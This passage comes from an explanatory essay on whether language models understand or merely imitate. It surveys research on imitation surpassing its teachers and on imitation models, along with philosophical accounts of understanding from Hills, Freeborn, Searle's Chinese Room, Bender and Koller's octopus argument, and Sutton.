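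Tracing a response to its source remains difficult even in tests where researchers know the right answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models further on a collection of invented encyclopedia articles, then tried to identify the article behind each response. They also included decoy articles on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. Their method averaged 52.2 out of 100 for placing the right source among its top ten candidates, compared with 37.3 for the best existing search method. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a model slightly towards and away from its own output, then checks which training texts the model predicts differently. The paper still calls the task "a fundamental open problem".

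### How an imitator can beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, a model trained to match people cannot outperform the best of them. Suppose that many players contribute equally to the training data in every position. The loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities. A model that samples from this average plays as if it picked a player at random for each move. The expected quality of its moves is therefore the average of the players' own, which cannot exceed that of the best player.

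The limit disappears if the model samples differently. Most chatbots have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before a token is drawn:

new probability of x = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the options that were already likely, and in the limit of T = 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

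Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and choose each of six other moves 10% of the time. At T = 0.5, the rule squares each probability, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each of the others. The best move's share is 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. Now suppose instead that players all choose the same bad move the other 60% of the time.

| Sampling | Best move played if errors are scattered | Best move played if everyone makes the same error |
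|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 40% | 40% |
| T = 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at a low temperature works like a vote among the players. It cancels errors that differ from player to player but reinforces an error that most of them share.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50-million-parameter transformers trained only to continue written records of Lichess games. They never gave the models the rules, the board or the players' ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, and at a temperature close to zero it played at roughly 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, where the lower temperature presumably avoided blunders that some players would have made.

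A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers think that stronger players differ less in their choices, so a vote has less to correct. The stronger group's moves did vary less in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, but the researchers could not measure this for rarer positions. Between about move 16 and the endgame, most positions occurred only once, so the model could not have taken a vote on them. To play well there, it had to apply what it had learned from other positions.

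This way of beating one's teachers differs from AlphaGo's because lowering the temperature makes rare moves even rarer. If one move has a probability of 0.50 and another 0.01, the first is 50 times as likely at T = 1 and 2,500 times as likely at T = 0.5. AlphaGo could use search to choose a move despite its low probability, which a vote cannot do. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

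Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways an imitator could do better than any of its sources. They invented a world of people, places and facts, had simulated experts write about it, and trained small language models on the text. Voting worked here too. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and wrong in different ways about the rest, a model that always chose its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time.

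A model can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field. If they each answered equally many questions from both fields, each would be right 60% of the time. A model that reproduced their text without changing the temperature would be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally on every subject. The model can also benefit when non-experts share a misconception, provided that the experts write enough of the text. In Abreu and colleagues' simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

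Both of these routes need somebody in the training data to have given the right answer. In the researchers' hardest test, no expert could answer the questions, because each required two facts that different experts knew. For example, a question might ask for the official language of the country where a certain person was born, when one expert knew the country and another knew its language. The training data included 80,000 combined facts like this, but only ones where one expert knew both parts. The model answered 34% of the new questions correctly. Guessing whichever answer of the right type occurred most often with the second relation (official language, in the example), much as an n-gram model might, would have scored 20%.

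The model could therefore do more than associate words that occur together. But it failed to combine the separate facts about two-thirds of the time, even though it had learned them almost perfectly. When the researchers had it write out the intermediate fact first, accuracy rose above 60%. Much of the difficulty seems to come from combining two facts within a single prediction.

### Imitating style without ability

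Imitation can also fall well short of its source. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, several groups tried to reproduce its abilities cheaply by training smaller models on its replies, and some claimed to have come close. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

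Tests with known answers gave a different result. On tasks that the imitation data hardly covered, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, and on some they got worse. In one example, both systems explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitator's was wrong throughout. The raters had often missed such errors because the answers were confident and well organised.

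Every reply in the training data shows ChatGPT's manner, but any particular fact appears in few or none, which probably explains why the models learned the manner first. Training on a narrow subject worked much better, and 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions about Wikipedia topics greatly improved accuracy on questions of that type. Starting from a larger pretrained model helped far more than adding imitation data. The experiment shows that a convincing style can hide a lack of ability, but the failures it found were in small models from 2023 that were trained to imitate ChatGPT's replies.

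Researchers now often train small models on a stronger model's step-by-step solutions, a technique called reasoning distillation. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that, in two families of models, choosing examples by the skills they involve worked better than choosing them at random. Worked solutions demonstrate a procedure, much like the documents that Ruis and colleagues found had influenced their models' mathematical reasoning.

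## What would count as understanding

A language model that has learned to find the slope of a line can do more than repeat what it has read, but philosophers disagree about whether that counts as understanding slopes. Freeborn complains that the two sides in the AI debate mostly talk past each other because they have never agreed on what "understanding" means.

Most of the disagreement is among five accounts of what it means to understand: being able to explain and infer; having an internal model; having a hierarchy of concepts, facts and principles; being answerable to rules; or grasping something consciously.

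### Four test cases

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build such a table, but Block argued that the machine would talk like an intelligent person even though all the intelligence came from the people who wrote the table. Beckmann and Queloz remark in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that people who deny language models any understanding in effect treat them as approximations of this machine.

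An n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short sequences, makes a second test case, and AlphaGo Zero makes a third.

The last case is a student of Go who has memorised the sentence "You cannot capture a group that has two eyes." The sentence is true because a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, including the points inside its eyes. A stone placed in one eye while the other is still open would have no empty point beside it, and most versions of the rules forbid such a move, so the opponent can never fill both eyes. The student knows none of this and can't tell whether a group on the board has two eyes.

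### The ability to explain and infer

The philosopher Alison Hills has given an influential account of what it takes to understand why something is so. Suppose that p is a fact and q is the reason for it, and that p′ and q′ are a similar fact and its reason. Someone who understands why p correctly believes that q is the reason, and can also:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
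- conclude that p from the information that q
- conclude that p′ from the information that q′
- give q as the explanation when told that p
- give q′ as the explanation when told that p′

In the Go example, p is the fact that a certain group is safe, and q is the fact that it has two eyes. A player with these abilities can see that a differently shaped group is safe for the same reason, and that a group with only one eye may be in danger.

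The student knows that groups with two eyes are safe but has none of these abilities. A teacher can pass on that fact in one sentence, but not the abilities. The philosopher Kunihisa Morita says that a person who comes to understand why something is so acquires new cognitive abilities, while a person who merely learns a fact does not. The n-gram model lacks these abilities too. It may print the sentence about eyes, but it has no useful counts for a question about a position that nobody has described before.

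AlphaGo Zero has some of the abilities on Hills's list. In positions that are new to it, it is usually right about which move is good and who is likely to win, but it can't give or follow an explanation. Requiring the full list would therefore exclude it. If each ability counts separately towards understanding, AlphaGo Zero has some understanding of Go. A good reason to count them separately is that people often understand things they can't explain. Freeborn gives the example of chess grandmasters, whose skill depends on recognising patterns they can't fully put into words.

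*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* gives another reason to think the list is too narrow, objecting that Hills's account of moral understanding leaves out the importance of first-personal experience. On that view, a person could give and follow every moral explanation and still lack something that comes only from experience.

Block's machine is the hardest case for Hills. It can explain why a group with two eyes is safe, rephrase the explanation on request and apply it to a new position, as long as the conversation is in the table. If having an ability means only giving the right answers, the machine understands everything people can talk about. Hills can reply that understanding also involves grasping how p depends on q well enough to control and manipulate that relationship. The table contains only separate conversations, not the relationship. But this reply makes understanding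 depend on how a system produces its answers, so the answers alone can't show whether it understands.

### An internal model

Freeborn puts this requirement at the centre of his account. He asks whether a system understands a particular property of some target, such as which player is winning in a game of Go. The system understands that property to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
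- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

An adequate model only has to be good enough for its purpose, so it may simplify or even distort. In AlphaGo Zero, the bridge principles are the code that turns a board into numbers and the network's output into a move. They count as part of the system because they are fixed in advance and run automatically. If a researcher later trains a probe to read something from the network, the probe may be evidence that the information is there, but it isn't part of how the system works out its answer.

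Freeborn distinguishes tracking from memorising partly by compression. Let D be the data, H a hypothesis about them, and L the number of bits needed to write something down. The hypothesis has captured a pattern only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D | H) is what remains to be written down once the hypothesis is known. Take the task of adding two numbers from 0 to 112, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and listing all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. Writing the rule in English takes a few hundred bits, and nothing remains to be listed.

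Compression isn't sufficient, because a system can compress the wrong thing. A program might recognise cows by the grass behind them, which is a real pattern in the photographs but isn't a feature of cows. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness. If a change doesn't affect the property being predicted, it shouldn't affect the prediction much either. In Go, for example, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change who is winning.

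Freeborn does not discuss AlphaGo, but his conditions are easy to apply to AlphaGo Zero. It estimates who will win and uses a simulation of the game to improve the estimate. Fixed code connects both to the board. Memory can't explain its success, because a game of Go soon reaches positions that have never occurred before. AlphaGo Zero therefore has some understanding of who is winning.

DeepMind supplied the rules, so part of the model is arguably DeepMind's own work. Freeborn faces the same problem in an experiment on the orbit of Mars. He built one system that could represent only elliptical orbits and trained it on observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe. It estimated the eccentricity, a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle, at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn accepts that much of this success comes from the built-in assumption that the orbit is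 an ellipse. He regards the system's understanding as genuine but conditional on that assumption, and the same description fits AlphaGo Zero.

Block's machine has no understanding on this account, because its table grows with every conversation it covers. The student doesn't understand either, having stored a sentence without being able to use it to work out whether a group is safe. Whether the n-gram model understands depends on the subject. It understands a little about word order, because it tracks some of how English words follow one another, but nothing about geography, because it can't distinguish Rwanda's northern neighbour from its southern one.

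### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which builds on the one before:

- Conceptual understanding: the system has a single internal representation for the many ways in which one thing can appear or be described.
- Understanding of the state of the world: the system connects these representations to form facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
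- Principled understanding: the system replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them.

They also say how to test for a concept. If a pattern of activity in a Go network represents eyes, it should appear for eyes of every shape and be strongest only when there is an eye. It should also affect the network's moves in a way that helps explain why the network plays well.

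The evidence about programs like AlphaGo Zero is incomplete. Probes by Tomlin and colleagues detected Go concepts in a similar network but couldn't show whether the network uses them. The program doesn't have to learn to know the current state of the board, because it receives the board as input. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones gives us less reason to credit such programs with knowing principles.

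Block's machine and the n-gram model have no concepts in this sense. Both treat "Rwanda" and "the country north of Burundi" as unrelated strings. The student has many concepts, including that of a stone, but hasn't connected the word "eye" to anything on the board.

### Answerability to rules

A trained pigeon might peck only at points on a board where a Go player could legally place a stone. Its behaviour would conform to the rules, but few people would say it was following them. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished conforming to a rule from obeying it. To obey a rule, one must act in a certain way because the rule requires it, and so must grasp the rule as a standard that one's actions can meet or fail to meet.

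John Haugeland, another American philosopher, applied a similar idea to chess. A chess player must tell legal moves from illegal ones and refuse to accept the illegal ones. Someone who doesn't mind if a rook moves diagonally is only pushing pieces around. Haugeland thought artificial intelligence lacked this commitment, and complained that computers don't give a damn.

By this standard, AlphaGo Zero doesn't understand Go. Its code sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, so the program never has to keep itself to the rules. If a programming error had changed the rules in the simulator, the program would have trained on the altered game in the same way. Losing a game changes the program's parameters, but the program has no stake in winning. Block's machine and the n-gram model have no commitment to any rules either.

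The student cares about getting things right and accepts correction, but doesn't understand why two eyes make a group safe. So commitment to the rules may be necessary for understanding, but it isn't sufficient.

Sellars also allowed for a case between conforming and obeying, in which a creature behaves as it does because of a pattern that it doesn't have in mind. A honeybee's dance directs other bees to food, and bees dance this way because natural selection favoured dances that did so. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero plays as it does because training favoured moves that won.

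Beckmann and Queloz discuss a weaker requirement, that a system be able to apply a concept incorrectly. Some philosophers think a system meets this requirement if it is open to correction by others. Others hold that an internal state can be wrong if it has the function of representing something, and that training can give it such a function. On either view, KataGo makes a mistake when it treats a doomed ring of stones as safe. The possibility of error is therefore too easy a requirement to rule out AlphaGo Zero, and those who say it fails the test of answerability must insist on commitment.

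### Conscious grasp and the Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules to match the symbols by shape, and passes back answers so good that the people outside believe he speaks Chinese.

Searle directed the argument against what he called Strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands language and really plays chess intelligently. He did not claim that no machine can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

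1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, Strong AI is false.

The first premise states what Strong AI claims, and the story of the room supports the second. Searle also argued that the man learns nothing because the program deals only with syntax, the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them. In his view, no amount of syntax is enough to produce semantics, which is what the symbols mean.

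The most common objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they hold that the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the database and the notes he makes, and he is only one part of it, like the central processor in a computer. The philosopher David Cole supports the point by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious. He would still understand English, even though none of the neurons would.

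Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and the database and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and could hold conversations in Chinese outside the room, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

Cole and Block replied that the man still wouldn't be identical to the system he had memorised. If somebody asked in Chinese what he had eaten for breakfast or how tall he was, the program's answer would not describe Searle. There might be two minds in one head, one understanding only English and the other only Chinese. The physicist Roger Penrose finds this unbelievable. He imagines the whole population of India carrying out the calculation and doubts that a disembodied understanding would accompany their work.

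The systems reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the man's ignorance alone, but it gives no reason to believe that the system understands. *Verbal parity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, combines it with another reply, which it credits to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. On this combined view, the room would understand Chinese if it produced its answers using an internal model of how things in the world are related, but it would understand nothing if it merely looked them up, like Block's machine. Freeborn also allows understanding to belong to a system as a whole.

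Searle's reply about memorising the rules assumes that if he understood Chinese, he would be aware of it, which is reasonable if understanding has to be conscious. In 2010 he described his argument as showing that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality means being about something). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this broader conclusion. It fits the view that understanding something means grasping it consciously. On that view, AlphaGo Zero doesn't understand Go unless it is conscious, and playing well is no evidence that it is. The student consciously understands the words of the sentence but not the reason it is true.

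Searle's Chinese Room argument, if sound, applies to AlphaGo as much as to language models. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play, or even that the symbols referred to chess. With enough time and paper, someone could work through AlphaGo Zero's calculations in the same way and learn nothing about Go. The argument doesn't depend on how well a program performs or whether it learned from people or from self-play. A critic who relies on it doesn't need to claim that language models merely copy, because by the same argument a program that copied nobody wouldn't understand either.

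### Robert Wright's objection

Robert Wright argues in *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, published in his newsletter Nonzero, that language models undermine Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle's rule book contains nothing about what the symbols mean, but a language model learns to place each word in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Wright's simplified example has two dimensions, an animal's deadliness and its speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). The model uses these positions to produce its answers. Wright concludes that a language model has some semantics, which Searle said no program could have.

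Searle could reply that these positions are also just symbols. The man in the room could multiply and add long lists of numbers without knowing that one list stood for "tiger". A reader commenting on Nonzero similarly objected that calling the numbers a map of "semantic space" only gives them a label. Wright's observation therefore weakens the appeal of the argument's second premise without refuting it. The premise is attractive if we picture a program as containing only rules for exchanging one string of symbols for another, and the observation counts against that picture.

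By Wright's definition, a system understands to the extent that it processes information in ways functionally comparable to those that matter for understanding in the human brain. He thinks language models have some, but not all, elements of understanding in this sense. He also argues that models which can identify an apple from a camera image connect words to things, which bears on how words get their reference. He accepts that if understanding requires subjective experience, nobody can tell whether a language model understands anything.

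In *Does AI Understand Things?* (2024), Wright discussed these claims with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The same reader thought Marcus had given many examples of models failing outside familiar patterns and Wright had not answered them. Such failures are evidence against understanding in Wright's functional sense, but they are irrelevant to the Chinese Room, which assumes that the man's answers are perfect.

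### How the verdicts differ

The accounts give different verdicts on the four cases.

| Account | Block's machine | N-gram model | Student | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to explain and infer | Yes, if right answers are enough | No | No | Some |
| Internal model | No | A trace, of word order | No | Some, of who is winning |
| Concepts, facts and principles | No | No | Has concepts, but not of an eye | Probably concepts, doubtful principles |
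| Answerability to rules | No | No | Commitment without understanding | No |
| Conscious grasp | No | No | Of the words only | No, unless conscious |

The comparison with AlphaGo depends on the assumption that a system can play Go superbly without understanding it. This is true if understanding requires commitment to rules or conscious grasp, but those standards exclude a language model regardless of how it learned to write. If understanding consists of abilities or an internal model, AlphaGo Zero has some understanding of Go, and the comparison doesn't count against language models. Whether a language model understands then depends on whether it has similar abilities or a similar model of the things it writes about.

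### Degrees and domains

Understanding comes in degrees, so a yes or no answer is often the wrong kind. Freeborn illustrates this with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe had some understanding of Mars's motion, since he recorded the planet's positions and could predict them a short time ahead. Johannes Kepler understood more, because he derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton went further and derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss went further still and explained that relationship by the way a field spreads out from a point in three dimensions.

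Freeborn's conditions can also be met to different degrees. A system understands a property better if its model is more compact and its predictions hold up under a wider range of changes. Pure memorisation is at the low end of this scale. Freeborn trained a small network to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, and found that a single network can move along the scale during training.

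The network was trained on 60% of the possible pairs. It soon answered these almost perfectly but still failed on most of the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs also rose sharply, to nearly perfect. Its internal scores for the possible answers had become organised around the sum of the two numbers, which is what the rule depends on. Researchers call this delayed change "grokking". Freeborn attributes it partly to a penalty on large parameters, which favours simpler solutions.

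Understanding also varies by subject. Somebody who can catch a ball understands something about how balls move, but would probably miss at first on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. The network that learned remainders learned nothing else about arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz think that understanding also varies within a single language model, because different tasks depend on different mechanisms. A model might reproduce one answer word for word from memory, base another on a shallow correlation and derive a third from a general principle. They therefore ask which mechanism handles a particular task, rather than whether language models in general understand.

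### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep networks often acquire real understanding, but usually as a patchwork of locally reliable rules rather than a few principles that apply everywhere. Such a network may predict very well and still fail after a small, irrelevant change to a problem, because the changed problem falls under a different rule. It may have learned a regularity that exists only in its training data. The quantities it represents internally may not be the ones that make the problem simple, or may be mixed together so that the network can't easily reuse them elsewhere.

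For example, besides the system limited to ellipses, Freeborn built one that learned directly how Mars's position in the sky changes with the date. It reproduced Brahe's observations and captured real patterns, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards. But it fitted a curve to the positions and contained nothing that corresponded to an orbit, so it couldn't be used to find the orbit's eccentricity.

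Freeborn gives several reasons why patchworks should be common. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and most of them aren't unified. Training improves the network in small steps, so it may find rules that work in many cases before it finds one that works in all. Once the patchwork predicts well, the error is low, so training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise it. A penalty on complexity can supply this pressure, as in the remainder task, but only if there is a simple rule that the network can represent.

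The hypothesis would explain why KataGo combines superhuman play with simple mistakes, but almost any mix of successes and failures could fit it after the fact. Researchers can test it only by using it to predict which changes will make a particular network fail. Freeborn's examples are small and tidy, and he leaves language models for later work. He thinks researchers should first ask whether a language model understands language, then whether this gives it an understanding of the world that language describes.

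People, like machines, can have patchy understanding. Freeborn suspects that much of what people understand is unspoken and piecemeal, including how to walk, play chess and use language.

### Do thin definitions change the subject?

Many people will feel that none of this is what they meant by understanding. Another reader commenting on Nonzero wrote that understanding is a kind of experience, and that separating the two redefines a common word. If understanding doesn't require experience, the reader argued, one might as well say that a thermostat understands when to turn on the heating.

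Wright replied that he and the reader define "understanding" differently. He added that if understanding includes experience, there is no point in discussing whether AI systems have it, because nobody can find out. This explains why his definition is useful but doesn't show that it is correct, since people may be asking about experience even if that question is hard to answer.

Freeborn offers his definition of understanding as what philosophers call an explication, a precise substitute for a vague idea, designed for a particular purpose. He says he isn't analysing the ordinary concept. He wants to give both sides conditions they can check, and he invites anyone who prefers a different notion to define it equally clearly. He doesn't claim that a system that meets his conditions has the strongest kinds of scientific understanding, which may require it to represent causes.

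His definition also keeps much of the word's ordinary meaning. People readily say that a child understands the difference between cats and dogs if the child can classify animals it has never seen, without asking what the child experiences. A thermostat responds to one quantity in one fixed way, so on Freeborn's scale it would have at most a trace of understanding, which is less absurd than saying simply that thermostats understand heating.

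His definition leaves out conscious experience. A critic may insist that understanding requires it. But the charge that language models only imitate is about how they learned and how they produce their answers, and no discovery about either would show whether they have experiences.

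## Whether text alone can teach a model about the world

A written record of a Go game lists the moves in order, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board position from it. A network trained only on such lists therefore has all the information it needs to work out where the stones are. Researchers have recovered board positions from networks trained this way on other games.

Text leaves out most details of what it describes. A letter that mentions a rope rarely gives the rope's length or describes how it feels to hold, and people in very different places could have written the same letter. Readers fill the gaps from their own experience, but a language model in pretraining has only the letter and a great deal of other text. Some critics conclude that no amount of text could teach a model what words mean or how the world works.

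### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) made the best-known argument for this conclusion, a year before the paper on stochastic parrots. The argument followed a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the controversy.

Bender and Koller call anything observable about language "form", such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. People use form to achieve something, for example to get somebody to open a window, and this purpose is their communicative intent. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

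M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding e means working out i from it. A listener does this with the help of e's conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use the expression. Conventional meaning also depends on something outside language, since there must be a way to check whether a sentence is true.

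The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.
2. Intents are about things outside language, including windows, bank accounts and worlds that a speaker imagines.
3. The training data of a language model contain expressions and nothing else.
4. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to show which intents or conventional meanings belong to them.
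5. Therefore, a system that trains only on expressions cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate the fourth premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

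O may pass as B while A makes small talk, because such messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't build the catapult. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes the sender understood her. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has, and O has no useful answer.

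The story contains two claims: that O doesn't understand the messages, and that its replies will sooner or later show this. Only the second can be tested from outside. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the model's output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots can suggest ways to use sticks against a bear, so they no longer fail this test. But many of them have also been trained on images and rewards, and Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems that learn by predicting strings.

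### What patterns in text can carry

The usual reply disputes the fourth premise. What people write about ropes depends partly on how ropes behave. People write that they coiled or cut a rope, or that it snapped under a load, but hardly ever that it shattered. A system that predicts these sentences well has learned that ropes bend and bear weight up to a limit. Since events cause much of what people write, the patterns in text preserve some of the structure of those events. Bender and Koller accept that whatever O learned reflects the islanders' intents and what their words mean, but they deny that reproducing the patterns is enough for meaningful communication.

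O also has much less text to learn from than a language model. It has overheard two people discussing their days, whereas a model's training text includes survival guides and instructions for tying knots. Bender and Koller intend their argument to hold for any amount of text, so they would not accept this as an answer. But the difference explains how a model could pass the bear test when O fails it.

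Text may also contain some of what, according to the third premise, is missing. Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the valid Java code on GitHub. They take the meaning of a program to be the outputs it gives for each input, and the model never sees a program run. But the code programmers write often includes tests that state the correct output for a given input. Ordinary text has similar passages. For example, somebody asks for the window to be opened, and the next sentence describes a guest opening it.

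O would have more trouble relying on patterns alone if it had to pick out the coconut from several objects in front of it, a test that Bender and Koller mention in passing. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point about a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words.

O might have learned from the messages that coconuts float and are heavier than limes. It could then try to identify the coconuts by putting objects in water and comparing their weights, but only if it already knew which experiences the words "float" and "heavy" describe. If O had a few such links between words and experience, it could use the patterns in the messages to work out many others. Without any, it would know how the words relate to one another but not what they stand for. The argument is therefore much stronger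 against the claim that text alone fixes what words refer to than against the claim that text teaches how things behave.

In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender still argues that readers imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text where none exists, and she blames companies for encouraging the illusion by having chatbots refer to themselves as "I". Some leaders in AI have replied that people are stochastic parrots too, since they also repeat what they hear. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender answers that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate.

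That answer concerns intent, not whether a model can handle new situations or whether its words refer to anything. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay that tries to separate the claims people make with the phrase, argues that the charge survives refutation because it was never a single argument. Evidence that a model can deal with the bear refutes one version of the charge but doesn't address Bender's point about intent.

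### Whether a model's words refer to anything

A model might learn a great deal about how people describe bats and still not refer to bats when it produces the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the model refers to nothing. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

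They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally assumes she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention helps decide which kind of bat her sentence was about, even when her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently.

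Many sentences with no ambiguous words raise the same problem. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and the conventions that give it one vary from place to place. A "boot" is footwear in Canada but may be part of a car in Britain, so which variety of English a speaker is using depends on her intention. If a language model has no intentions, nothing settles which comparison its sentences make or which variety of English they are in.

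There are two main replies to the second premise. The first is that a speaker can refer to something by relying on other people. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, yet people can talk about him because their use of the name goes back, through a long chain of speakers, to people who knew him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have histories of this kind, so a model's words may refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that relying on others doesn't remove the need for intentions. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, that speaker's intention determines what she has reported. They think people seldom use ambiguous words this way.

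Their answer works better for "bat" than for "Aristotle". The model was trained on "bat" in both senses, so its history with the word doesn't determine which sense applies, but most uses of "Aristotle" in the training text trace back to the same philosopher.

The other reply does not rely on intentions. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside a language model could be about anything in the world, which they call the "vector grounding problem". They argue that training can give internal states a function, much as natural selection gave one to the honeybee's dance. If training preserved a state because it tracked something in the world, tracking that thing is the state's function, and the state is wrong when it fails to track it.

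This suggests an answer to the problem of ambiguity. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a model's vector for "bat" loses its animal features when "baseball" appears nearby. If a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window and adds that it is flapping its wings, the vector for "bat" probably carried animal features when the model wrote the second part. Something inside the model would then have favoured one reading. As with the octopus and the coconut, a critic can respond that these features connect the word only with other words, such as "wings", and not with an actual bat.

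Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what a model writes. A medical chatbot's advice could be correct even if it were meaningless in their sense.

### Predicting people and predicting events

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a different objection. He set it out in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. Whether words refer plays no part in it. Sutton's complaint is that language models learn about the wrong thing:

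1. A model of the world enables a system to predict what will happen, including what will follow from its own actions.
2. A language model learns to predict what a person would say. People have a model of the world, and the language model only mimics them.
3. Predicting the next token is not a real goal, because the prediction doesn't influence anything outside the system.
4. Without a goal, there is no right or wrong thing to say, and so no ground truth, meaning no independent standard that could show the model to be mistaken.
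5. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true. Where there is no ground truth there can be no prior knowledge, so pretraining doesn't give a system a starting point from which to learn by experience.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that brings reward. A system can have beliefs about which action that is, act on them and find out whether they were correct.

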